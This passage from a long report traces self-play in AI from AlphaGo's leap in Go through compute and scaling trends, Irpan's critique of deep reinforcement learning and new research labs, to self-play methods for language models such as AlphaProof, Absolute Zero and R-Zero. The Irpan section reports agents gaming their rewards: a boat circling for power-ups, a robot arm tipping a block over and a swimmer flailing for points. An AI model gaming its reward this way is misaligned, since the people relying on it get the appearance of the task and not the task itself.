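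The best forecast came from the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita, who in 2011 extrapolated past progress and predicted superhuman play in 2015. Brundage counts this as one year off. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace 2020) dates superhuman play to 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked Ke Jie, which would make the forecast two years early. On either date, Yamashita's extrapolation was more accurate than Coulom's expert judgement. But if he had extrapolated again in 2014, he would probably have predicted a later date, because progress had recently slowed.

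### How many years ahead was it?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who thinks AI could improve very abruptly, claims that AlphaGo "broke trends on Go performance" (quoted in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*). He thinks this is significant because AlphaGo contained little new technology.

The natural place to look for a measurement is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study last substantially updated in 2020. AI Impacts is a research group that studies the likely course of AI. It defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above the earlier trend, and measures its size in years:

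size = (new level − last level) / earlier progress per year − years elapsed.

If a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and now jumps to 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five years, a discontinuity of 95 years. The researchers call a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large. They looked at 38 trends in about 21 areas, chosen because a jump seemed likely, and found ten events that clearly produced a large discontinuity. Nuclear weapons, for instance, brought roughly 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per unit of weight.

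The study gives no number of years for Go because Go is not among its completed cases. The omission is notable because AI Impacts called Go strength adjusted for hardware a "particularly important" case to check in its list of research projects, which Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* quotes. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* says the group has heard claims that AlphaZero was a discontinuity in playing several games with one system, but has not investigated them.

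The study covers two other parts of AI, and neither had a ten-year jump. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and started the deep-learning boom, wasn't a jump of that size, although there were only two years of earlier results to compare it with. In chess, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds no jump above ten years between 1984 and 2018. The most notable was a four-year jump in 2008, partly because the association that produced the ratings moved to faster computers that year. Grace reports that this raised the average program's rating by 120 points, more than two years of normal progress.

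The same formula gives a rough estimate for Go. In 2013, Crazy Stone needed four stones to beat Ishida. At one stone a year, programs would have caught up with him in 2017. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol without a handicap in March 2016, about a year early. Ishida was in his sixties, and a champion in his prime might have been a stone or two stronger, so AlphaGo was perhaps two or three years early. This estimate starts from a single exhibition game, but it agrees with Brundage's judgement that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of schedule.

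An estimate in Elo points gives a much larger leap. If computing power doubled every 18 to 24 months, each doubling added 100 points, and hardware supplied half the progress, then programs gained about 100 to 130 points a year. The weakest version of AlphaGo that DeepMind tested was rated around 2,200, only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. AlphaGo Fan was rated 3,144, a gap equal to seven to nine years of progress at that rate. Over the next two years, the rating of the best AlphaGo version rose by another 2,041 points, equal to 15 to 20 years of progress. The investment firm ARK Invest estimates that AlphaGo made ten years of progress in one, but this is a promotional estimate rather than a careful study.

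The Elo figures are probably too high. A stone is worth more Elo points between strong players, who seldom waste an advantage, so a yearly rate measured on weaker programs makes later gains look larger than they were. Games between closely related programs can also exaggerate the differences between them. But the handicap estimate covers only the climb to champion level and omits the later gains of AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. The two estimates are compatible if Go programs reached champion level one to three years early and then kept improving several times faster than before. Whether that amounts to a ten-year discontinuity depends on whether the versions are counted separately or as one event.

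### Hardware, money and ideas

Brundage's main argument is that AlphaGo should be compared with earlier programs only after adjusting for hardware, data and effort. AlphaGo's largest version used 280 graphics processors and 1,920 ordinary ones, far more than any earlier Go program. Crazy Stone used no graphics processors. In DeepMind's own tests, AlphaGo had the rating of around 2,200 mentioned above, which is amateur level, when it ran on one graphics processor and 48 ordinary ones. On the largest cluster it exceeded 3,000, which is professional level. Going from one graphics processor to 280 takes about eight doublings, so each doubling added at least 100 points on average, much as Grace had found for older programs.

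The headline result therefore compared a small program on modest hardware with a large one on a huge cluster. Brundage concludes that AlphaGo was probably better than its rivals on equal hardware, but by much less than the gap in raw ratings. He adds that if DeepMind had started the same project 10 or 20 years later, better hardware alone might have taken it from amateur to superhuman level in one leap.

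However, faster hardware helps only a program that can use it. The Go programs of the 1980s and 1990s gained almost nothing from faster computers, and later programs gained less with each doubling, so Crazy Stone might not have reached professional level on AlphaGo's cluster. Brundage himself notes that AlphaGo beat all existing programs even without tree search, which is hard to explain by hardware alone.

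The hardware used during play also can't explain the improvement after the Lee Sedol match, since AlphaGo Zero was much stronger than AlphaGo Lee with a twelfth as many TPUs. Better network design seems to account for a good part of that gain, but the published experiments don't show how much of the rest came from the new training loop and how much from the computing used in training.

The change in effort was just as large as the change in hardware. In 2013, Grace found that individuals, pairs and university groups wrote nearly all Go programs. Facebook had one or two people on its program. DeepMind had 15 to 20, including David Silver and Aja Huang, who both knew computer Go well. A trend set by hobbyists and small academic groups is a poor guide to what a large company can do when it enters the field. The public record also can't show whether progress was smooth inside DeepMind. Issawiki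 asks how good the second-best design was and how many designs the team discarded. If there were many intermediate versions, the leap came partly from publishing only the best ones.

Money mattered less once the methods were public. Within roughly a year, KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo with about a fiftieth of the computing. In image recognition, OpenAI found that the computing needed to train a model to a fixed level halved every 17 months. At that rate, a fiftyfold gain would take about eight years. Go had attracted far less effort than image recognition, so there were probably more easy improvements left to find.

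### How much computing went into training?

The best-known chart of this period, from OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (Amodei and Hernandez, 2018), put AlphaGo Zero at the top. Amodei and Hernandez estimated that the computing used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold in a little over five years since AlexNet, doubling every 3.4 months. If it had doubled every two years, as the number of transistors on a chip did, it would have grown about sevenfold. The remaining factor of over 40,000 came from using many more chips, designing chips for neural networks, and running them for longer. All of this cost money, so the trend reflects what companies were willing to spend as well as what hardware could do.

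That pace didn't last. A doubling every 3.4 months means more than elevenfold growth a year, while Epoch AI's longer series shows the computing used to train leading models growing four- to fivefold a year since 2010. AlphaGo Zero also used far more computing than other systems of its time, so a trend line drawn through it would look steep. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, some 70 times the 3 × 10²³ estimated for AlphaGo Zero's longer run. At the pace in *AI and Compute*, the largest run of early 2023 would have been several hundred thousand times as large as AlphaGo Zero's.

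Spending is still rising quickly. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Those budgets cover serving customers as well as training, so they aren't directly comparable with the figures for training runs.

### Does strength rise smoothly with computing?

A sudden increase in the computing used to train a self-taught program is enough to make its strength jump if strength rises smoothly with computing, but strength could also jump while computing grows steadily if it depends on crossing certain thresholds. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) tested how strength depends on computing by training AlphaZero-style programs on Hex, the connection game that Anthony and colleagues had used for Expert Iteration.

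Hex suits the question because its rules are simple and stay the same on a board of any size. Jones trained about 200 networks, from a single layer of one unit to eight layers of 1,024 units each, on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and had the snapshots for each board size play one another, for a total of about 700 million games. An existing program called MoHex can play perfectly on boards this small, so he set perfect play at zero Elo and rated everything else below it. Training took only about 500 hours on graphics processors.

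For each board size, he then took the best rating that any network had reached with a given amount of computing. Between random and perfect play, these best ratings closely follow

Elo = 510 · log₁₀ C − 430 · b − 4,400,

where C is the number of operations used in training and b is the width of the board. Ten times as much computing adds about 500 points on any board. Each extra row and column costs 430 points, so reaching perfect play takes about seven times as much computing as on the next smaller board. On the 9 × 9 board, the formula reaches zero at about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations, roughly a twenty-millionth of AlphaGo Zero's longer run.

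Jones wondered whether strength would jump, which might mean that the network had discovered a key idea, but he found no jumps. A formula fitted only to small boards predicted results on larger ones, and the error shrank quickly as he fitted it to more board sizes.

A program with twice its opponent's training computing wins about two thirds of the games. Jones notes that a simple game of chance gives the same result. Each player draws random numbers in proportion to its computing, and the highest number wins. If one player draws 200 numbers and the other draws 100, the first player has the highest of the 300 two thirds of the time. Perhaps training in Hex amounts to sampling strategies and keeping the best, though Jones presents the match only as a coincidence worth checking in other games. The match is also inexact, since the game of chance implies 400 Elo points for ten times the computing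 and he measured 500.

*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes later work by Neumann and Gros, who found a similar pattern in Connect Four and Pentago, for network size as well as computing. They express a player's strength as γ, defined so that A beats B with probability γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B). An Elo rating is 400 times the logarithm of γ, plus a constant, so if the rating rises with the logarithm of computing, γ rises as a power of computing. That power is 1 in the game of chance and about 1.3 in Jones's figures for Hex.

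Jones also found that each tenfold increase in training compute let a program play at the same strength with about a fifteenth of the search during play. A network that needed 64 positions per search would need only about four after ten times as much training. This trade-off holds until the search is down to a single position. He was surprised that training could replace search so readily, because a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's play in all of them.

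This supports an ordinary explanation of the leap in Go. DeepMind used far more computing for training than anyone had before, and programs of this kind get steadily stronger as computing grows. But Jones studied a single method that already worked, on small boards where the maximum strength was known. His formula describes how AlphaZero improves with more computing, but it doesn't show how much strength Go programs gained from the discovery of the method itself. Jones also acknowledges that progress may be smoother in Hex than in other games because its rules are so simple.

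### Winning after only a human's share of games

More computing made Go programs superhuman, but they still didn't learn from games as efficiently as people do. In a survey led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts in 2016, soon after the Lee Sedol match, AI researchers estimated when a program would beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players had played. The question gave Lee Sedol's lifetime total as about 50,000 games. The median answer was a little under 18 years, or about 2034.

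None of the leading Go programs has come close to meeting this condition. Even KataGo's 19-day run took 84 times the number of games assumed for Lee, and AlphaGo Zero's longer run took 580 times that number. EfficientZero's results on Atari suggest that better methods can greatly reduce the amount of practice needed, but most Atari games are far easier to learn than Go.

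## How large was the surge of interest, and did it last?

The Go matches reached far more people than research results usually do. DeepMind estimates that over 200 million people watched Lee Sedol play AlphaGo. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google China, gives 280 million for China alone in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*. Both figures are loose, and they measure interest in a match rather than in the method behind it. Papers and company accounts are better evidence of professional interest. But deep learning was already booming by 2016, so it is hard to tell how much of the later growth came from self-play.

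### Papers, conferences and accounts

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, used Google Scholar searches to count RL publications per year and found rapid growth. They attribute it to promising results in Go, robotics, Atari and competitive video games. Their paper appeared in September 2017, a month before AlphaGo Zero, so AlphaGo Zero can't explain any of this growth, though the first AlphaGo may explain some of it.

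*A Brief Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), published a month earlier, gives most of the credit to deep learning, which let RL handle problems that had been too large for it. It traces the start of the "revolution" to DQN, DeepMind's Atari program, which did not use self-play.

NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference, received 1,838 submissions in 2015, 3,240 in 2017 and 6,743 in 2019. Submissions grew somewhat faster after AlphaGo Zero than before it, but most of the papers had nothing to do with RL.

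DeepMind's accounts show how much Google was willing to spend. The company lost about £302 million in 2017, £470 million in 2018 and £477 million in 2019, then made a profit of £44 million in 2020. Almost all of its income comes from other companies in the same group, which paid it £826 million in 2020, about three times as much as the year before, so the profit doesn't show that game-playing had begun to make money. The accounts also don't separate work on games from work on health care or protein folding.

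Few start-ups of the period sold self-play itself, probably because few customers have problems that resemble a two-player game. InstaDeep, a London company, was one of the more successful firms using RL more broadly, first for industrial planning and later for biology. The drug company BioNTech agreed to buy it in 2023 for about £362 million, plus up to £200 million if it met certain targets.

### Did Go lead to China's AI plan?

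In July 2017, China's State Council issued a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth over a trillion yuan. Ke Jie had lost his last game to AlphaGo Master less than two months earlier. Kai-Fu Lee calls the AlphaGo matches China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into spending heavily on science in the late 1950s.

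The best evidence for a causal link is the testimony of two professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI. They told *The New York Times* that month that Lee Sedol's defeat had made a deep impression on politicians and helped bring new money into the field. They were in a position to know, although they worked in the field that received the money.

The dates suggest a weaker link. The State Council had already named AI as a priority in its "Internet Plus" guidelines of July 2015, three months before AlphaGo's first match against a professional. In May 2016, several Chinese ministries published a three-year plan for AI. The White House released an AI research strategy that October, which gave Chinese officials another reason to act. The match against Ke Jie probably came too late to matter much, because the State Council's plan is dated only six weeks after it. The Chinese authorities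 also stopped broadcasters from showing that match live, which would be odd if they saw it as a national wake-up call.

The 2016 match probably made AI more urgent for a government that already intended to support it. But the plan covers AI in general, from computer chips to hospitals, so it is weak evidence of interest in self-play.

### Irpan's doubts

Four months after AlphaGo Zero, Irpan (2018), a robotics researcher at Google Brain, published *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, a long essay on why deep reinforcement learning (RL), which uses deep neural networks, seldom worked outside games. He writes that when people ask whether deep RL can solve their problem, he tells them it can't, and that he thinks this is right at least 70 per cent of the time. He expected it to work eventually.

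One problem was the amount of practice reinforcement learning needed. Rainbow, then a leading Atari program, took about 18 million frames, or 83 hours of play, to reach a median score equal to the human testers'. Most people learn these games in minutes. Irpan adds that a program can often do better with no learning at all. Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search beat DQN at Atari when it could use the game's own software to look ahead, an advantage AlphaZero also had. He concedes that the comparison is unfair, but someone who only wants a good result may not care.

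Another problem was designing the reward. In a boat-racing game, a program earned points for passing checkpoints and collecting power-ups, and it learned to collect power-ups indefinitely because that scored more than finishing the race. In another case, a simulated robot arm had to stack a red block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it according to the height of the red block's bottom face, and it learned to tip the block over, which raised that face without lifting the block. Rewarding only the finished stack can avoid such tricks, but then a program that starts with random movements may never earn a reward.

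Even with a good reward, a program can settle on a poor solution. Irpan describes a simulated two-legged robot called HalfCheetah, which earned rewards for moving forwards and learned to do so on its back. He guesses that it first found that falling forwards was better than standing still, then that a backflip was better than a fall. By then, it was easier to learn to push itself along on its back than to get up and run.

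Results also depended heavily on luck. Irpan trained a program ten times to balance a pendulum, a very simple task. He changed only the random seed, the number that determines the program's random choices. Three runs failed, and he says researchers count a 30 per cent failure rate as working. If a supervised-learning program did no better than chance that often, he would be almost sure it had a bug. In RL, he can't tell whether a failure is due to a bug, a bad setting or bad luck.

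One of Irpan's examples is relevant to training against copies. Researchers trained pairs of programs to play laser tag and repeated the training with five random seeds. Each pair learned to chase and shoot each other. Players matched with partners from other runs did not do this well, because each had learned to deal with only one partner. Irpan suspects that self-play reduces this problem when both players learn at the same pace, since neither can learn to exploit a weaker opponent.

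He looked for practical uses of deep RL and found only two good examples, both at Google: saving electricity in data centres and designing neural networks automatically. He then listed what the successes of deep RL had in common. The program could generate almost unlimited experience and learn through self-play, its designers had simplified the problem, and the reward was clear and couldn't be cheated. Any intermediate rewards the designers had to add came often. None of these conditions is strictly necessary, but Go meets nearly all of them and a kitchen robot meets almost none, so researchers could infer little from AlphaGo Zero's success about how the method would do elsewhere.

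Some of his complaints are still more valid than others. EfficientZero later passed the human median with roughly a fortieth of the practice that Rainbow needed, although on a smaller set of Atari games. Better algorithms can't remove the difficulty of writing down the right reward in the same way, because that difficulty comes from the task.

### Results that changed with the random seed

Irpan relied partly on Henderson and colleagues, who had tested the reliability of published results in deep RL. They studied four widely used algorithms on simulated robots. In one experiment, they trained the algorithm TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the random seed, then split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves looked like those of two different algorithms, and a standard statistical test gave a probability of 0.0016 for such a difference arising by chance.

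There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose theirs. Irpan says the result can happen "with careful selection". The experiment therefore shows how misleading five runs can be, but not how often this happens. The danger was real because some published papers reported only the best of several runs or averaged fewer than five.

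The code mattered as much as luck. Henderson and colleagues compared different versions of the same algorithms, using the same settings, including a network with two layers of 64 units:

| Algorithm | Code | Average score on HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO | Original | 1,939 |
| TRPO | rllab | 834 |
| TRPO | OpenAI Baselines | 205 |
| DDPG | OpenAI Baselines | 4,198 |
| DDPG | rllab++ | 2,771 |
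| DDPG | rllab | 1,573 |

A researcher could have made a new method seem nine times better just by comparing it with the weakest version of TRPO. Small design changes could have equally large effects. PPO, the algorithm OpenAI later used for its Dota 2 program, scored 2,201 on HalfCheetah with the small network and −1,180 with a larger one.

An agent could also get a high score without learning the task. A simulated swimmer earned about 130 points by curling up and flailing, so its learning curve rose even though it never learned to swim. Apparent improvements were often too uncertain to show which algorithm was better. On a walking task, one algorithm scored 44 per cent higher than another on average, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 81 per cent lower to 112 per cent higher.

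These experiments didn't include self-play at board games, where several groups successfully rebuilt DeepMind's method. A clear result and a well-matched opponent probably leave fewer ways for training to go wrong. But AlphaZero's training was so expensive that hardly anyone could afford to repeat it ten times with different seeds.

Researchers have continued to cite these criticisms. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) cites both Irpan and Henderson and colleagues, and *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) cites Henderson and colleagues. Researchers disagreed about how much had improved. Two years after Irpan's essay, Tessler claimed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that new methods had dealt with most of the problems Irpan raised, including the need for vast amounts of data and the lack of a reward function.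 Another article on the same university blog, *Why does reinforcement learning not work (for you)?*, agreed with the pessimists that RL worked only with huge amounts of data and on problems where a program could practise on the test itself.

A different criticism was that learning from scratch was a strange goal. The Gradient's *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw* asks the reader to imagine learning a board game from a friend who explains the legal moves but not the aim. The beginner loses thousands of games before barely winning one, whereas a person would ask what the aim was. The comparison is a little unfair to AlphaGo Zero, which could practise very quickly, but it fits any task where practice is slow or expensive.

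### Language models take over, and RL returns

While critics and optimists were still debating self-play, much of the field's attention moved to language models. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, and ChatGPT made such models famous in November 2022. These models learn mainly by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of human writing, so they rely far more on human knowledge than programs that learn from the rules alone.

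The large laboratories reorganised accordingly. OpenAI disbanded its robotics team, which had used RL to train a robot hand to handle a Rubik's Cube. DeepMind closed the Edmonton laboratory that Richard Sutton had helped lead, and came to focus on Google's Gemini models. David Silver, who had led the work on AlphaGo, also played a central part in building Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*.

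RL was still used in these years, but in a smaller role. OpenAI used it in the last stage of training ChatGPT, with rewards from a second model trained to predict which answers people preferred. Irpan had listed both ideas among his plausible futures for RL. One was to use RL only for fine-tuning, after a faster method had given the program a good start, as in the first AlphaGo. The other was to learn the reward from human ratings instead of writing it by hand.

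RL became much more prominent from September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a language model trained with RL to work through problems step by step before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1, and described its training in enough detail for others to copy it. Both companies relied heavily on verifiable rewards, such as a reward for a correct mathematical answer. In March 2025, Sutton and Andrew Barto received the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on RL.

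Interest in RL lasted, with a dip in the middle, but interest in learning from the rules alone mostly did not. The reasoning models were first trained on human text, and they seldom trained against copies of themselves because learning to solve mathematics problems requires a way to check answers, not an opponent.

### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver's London company, Ineffable Intelligence, is the largest recent bet on a return to the older idea. Silver argues that language models can't reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because they only recombine what humans have written. Constantin (2026), in *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it*, describes his alternative as agents that learn by acting in simulated worlds and so discover things nobody has written down. Silver and Sutton had made the case for this approach in a 2025 paper on what they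 call the "era of experience".

Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, traces the company's early history through British company records. Geordie Rose, a Canadian entrepreneur and friend of Silver's, set it up in November 2025, and Silver became a director in January 2026 after leaving DeepMind. In April, five months after it was set up, the company raised $1.1 billion in its first round of venture funding, the largest such round ever in Europe.

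Kahn gives the resulting valuation as $5 billion. The Dutch site Welingelichte Kringen gives $5.1 billion in *AI slaat verkeerde weg in, zegt toponderzoeker (en dit is zijn oplossing)*, and lists Nvidia, Google and a British state fund for AI among the investors. The difference is probably rounding. In the February talks that The Decoder described, the company was valued at about $4 billion before the new money, and adding that $1.1 billion gives $5.1 billion.

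Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, reports that Ineffable chose Google Cloud in June to supply its computing, on Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips. In September, the company gave six new senior employees the title of cofounder. Four came from DeepMind, and three of those, Chris Apps, Wojciech Czarnecki and Junhyuk Oh, had worked with Silver on the StarCraft program AlphaStar. Constantin concludes that Silver is rebuilding a particular team from DeepMind's game-playing years.

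The new team's past work suggests where the difficulties will be. AlphaStar needed human games to get started, and a simulated world rich enough to teach a program science would be much harder to build than StarCraft. Czarnecki led the spinning-top paper on cycles in self-play. Another of the six, Alexandre Laterre, formerly ran research at InstaDeep, where he and colleagues published a method called Ranked Reward in 2018. It applies self-play to problems with no opponent, such as packing boxes. The program counts an attempt as a win if it beats most of its own recent scores and as a loss otherwise. This keeps the task at about the right difficulty as the program improves, but someone still has to define the score.

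Silver's ambitions go far beyond packing boxes, and he has compared the breakthrough he hopes for with Darwin's theory of evolution. The company had no product in September 2026, and later news coverage reports no research result, so the $1.1 billion mostly measures investors' confidence in Silver.

### Oak Lab and the other new laboratories

Sutton started a company, Oak Lab, in July 2026. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports that he founded it in Toronto with his former student Khurram Javed. Both had worked at Keen Technologies, game programmer John Carmack's AI company. According to The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton's new venture*, they left because they wanted to rethink deep learning entirely. Sutton calls current methods "weak and inefficient".

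Oak Lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters, or adjustable weights, that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. A single modern AI chip uses many times more. Neither founder has announced a date, and reaching the goal would require large advances in both hardware and algorithms.

Although Sutton and Silver wrote their 2025 paper together, their companies are taking different approaches. Sutton and Javed want algorithms that learn from each experience as it happens, without storing or replaying it. AlphaGo Zero instead trained on a large store of past games. Sutton and Javed also hold what they call the big world hypothesis, which Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises as the claim that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. If so, an agent's picture of the world will always be an approximation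 that it has to keep correcting. This is a reason to doubt that practice in the simulated worlds Silver's company plans to use will be enough. The problem doesn't arise in Go, because the simulator and the game are the same thing.

Both firms belong to a larger wave of research companies founded by well-known scientists. *The Economist* counted 29 such companies founded over two years, which together raised $23 billion, according to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* Fewer than 35 per cent of them had released a commercial product. Ineffable's $1.1 billion equals about 5 per cent of the $23 billion. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has reportedly raised $8 billion.

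A connection with AlphaGo still helps in launching a company, whatever method the company uses. In October 2026, Thore Graepel, another of AlphaGo's creators, launched a London laboratory called Metis Reasoning. Its founders are concerned that the arguments today's models produce "basically can't be trusted", as one of them says in *Metis Reasoning* (Constantin, 2026).

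## Can language models improve by self-play?

Self-play suits Go because the rules determine who won, a simulator can play out any move with very little computation, and the opponent gets harder as the player improves. Most tasks people give language models lack all three. No rule determines whether a business plan is good, no simulator can predict how customers will react to it, and there is no opponent. Researchers have therefore looked for substitutes. A program that checks answers can stand in for the rules, and a copy of the model that sets increasingly hard tasks can stand in for the opponent.

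The language models below had all already been pretrained, or trained to predict the next word, on human writing that includes mathematics and computer code. Researchers who advertise "zero data" mean that they added no human examples after pretraining. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) proposes using self-play for pretraining itself, but the better-known systems all start with a pretrained model.

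### A proof checker as the rules

Mathematics offers the closest equivalent to the rules of a game. Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and proofs so that a computer can check every step. Proving a theorem in Lean can be treated as a game in which a position is a list of statements that still need proof. A move is a short command called a tactic, such as one that splits a problem into cases. Lean either rejects the command or replaces the statement with simpler ones, and the proof is complete when no statements are left. To prove that n² + n is always even, for instance, a player could split the problem into even and odd n and then prove each case.

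AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, plays this game with a pretrained language model and AlphaZero's learning algorithm. The model suggests tactics, a search tries them out, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Because Lean checks every proof, AlphaProof can't earn a reward for an argument that merely looks convincing. It uses AlphaZero's loop of search and training, but it has no opponent, so this isn't self-play in the strict sense.

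Every game of Go starts from the same empty board, but a theorem prover needs a constant supply of new statements. DeepMind used a language model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean, which produced 80 million statements according to the Japanese press release from Nature Asia (2025). A bad translation does little harm because AlphaProof can still try to prove or disprove the resulting statement. For a hard contest problem, AlphaProof also generated variations and trained on them until it proved the original.

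In July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a separate geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, had solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof solved three of the four, and the combined score was equivalent to a silver medal, the first medal-level result by an AI system. The conditions were easier than the students' in some ways. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the computation took several days (Science Media Centre Spain, *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad*, 2025), while students get nine hours. The full paper appeared in *Nature* in November 2025, and the researchers acknowledge limitations on other kinds of difficult problems, according to the English press release from Nature Asia (2025).

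### Rewards without worked solutions

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek released alongside R1 in January 2025, learned from a simpler check. The model received a question with a known answer, wrote out its reasoning, and earned a reward if its final answer was right. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that DeepSeek gave the model no worked solutions to imitate, from people or from other models.

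Systems of this kind often use a training method called GRPO. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer *i* receives a score

A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r),

where *r* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. Suppose two of eight answers are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every answer equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

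A random noughts-and-crosses player has the same problem against a perfect opponent. If the model answers a question correctly with probability *p*, the variance of its reward is p(1 − p), which is largest when *p* is one half. A good question is therefore one that the model answers correctly about half the time, just as a good opponent is one it beats about half the time. But the questions in a fixed collection don't get harder as the model improves.

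DeepSeek-R1-Zero therefore resembles AlphaGo Zero less than its name suggests. Its reinforcement learning used no examples of good reasoning, just as AlphaGo Zero's used no examples of good moves. But people wrote the questions and supplied the answers for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had already learned from a great deal of human reasoning in pretraining.

### A model that sets its own tasks

Zhao and colleagues removed the human questions as well. In their Absolute Zero Reasoner, a single language model proposes short programming tasks and then solves them, while the programming language Python works out the correct answers. Each task involves a program, an input and an output, one of which is hidden. Suppose the program reverses a list and drops the first item, so that [3, 1, 2] becomes [1, 3]. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that produces it, or write the program after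 seeing several inputs and outputs. Any input that produces the right output counts as correct, so [3, 1, 7] would also be accepted.

Before accepting a proposed task, the system checks that the program runs without errors, avoids packages that could damage the computer, and gives the same output when run twice. Training began with one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and Zhao and colleagues say that the model could have started without it.

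To keep the tasks at a useful difficulty, the model earns a reward for each proposal that depends on the solve rate *s*, the share of its own attempts that succeed:

reward = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − s otherwise.

Zhao and colleagues describe this reward as favouring moderate difficulty, although the formula gives the most to the hardest task that the model solves at least once. The average reward is closer to their description, because the model often fails every attempt at a very hard task, which then earns nothing. If the model has a probability *p* of success on each attempt and makes, say, eight attempts, the average reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸. A task with a 1 per cent chance of success earns only 0.07 on average, and one with an even chance earns 0.50. The best task has a chance of about 26 per cent and earns 0.65.

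The researchers tested the trained models on standard coding and mathematics problems that they had not used in training:

| Starting model | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion weights | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 16.0 | 19.2 |

The gains were larger for the larger Qwen models. The 7-billion-parameter coder model improved by 15.2 points in mathematics, even though it practiced only on programming tasks. Its overall average was 1.8 points above the best earlier model of that size, which had trained on 57,000 human-selected problems.

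That comparison is unclear because the earlier model started from the general version of Qwen2.5, not the coder version. When Absolute Zero also started from the general version, it scored about 46.8, compared with 48.6 for the model trained on human problems. Among the models that started from the coder version, Absolute Zero was well ahead. On Llama, Absolute Zero gained 3.2 points, while the researchers' comparison model trained on human data gained 4.5. Self-made tasks were therefore roughly as good as human ones in these experiments, and neither was better in every case. The Llama version of Absolute Zero also occasionally wrote what the researchers call concerning chains of thought.

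### Letting the model vote on the answers

Python can't check every kind of question. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, tried to do without an outside checker. They made two copies of a language model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them, and trained each in turn. The Solver answers every question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the official one. The Challenger's reward is

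1 − 2|p − ½|,

where *p* is the share of answers that agree with the official one. This reward is 1 when half agree and 0 when all do. The Challenger also loses reward for repetition. If a quarter of the questions in a batch are similar to one another, each of them loses 0.25. In every round the Challenger writes 8,000 questions, and the Solver trains only on those where between three and seven answers agree.

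Huang and colleagues report that three rounds raised the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks by 6.49 points for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. Their detailed results show a slightly larger rise, from 42.57 to 49.93. About a third of this gain also appeared when an untrained Challenger wrote the questions. The same model averaged about 50.5 when trained on questions with human-supplied answers, so R-Zero nearly matched human data. Using R-Zero first and human data afterwards beat human data alone by 2.35 points.

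The vote can be wrong, however. If five of ten answers share the same mistake and three are right, training pushes the Solver towards the mistake. Huang and colleagues checked the winning answers to 200 questions from each round against those of a stronger model, GPT-4o. As the questions became harder, the vote became less reliable. The winning answer matched GPT-4o's for 79 per cent of the questions in the first round, 69 per cent in the second and 63 per cent in the third.

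After a fourth round, the model's performance fell sharply. Smaller models peaked sooner, the smallest after a single round. Wrong answers don't fully explain these declines, because the smallest model began to decline when about 71 per cent of its official answers were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving at 49 per cent. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model trained only on its own output gradually loses variety and amplifies its biases.

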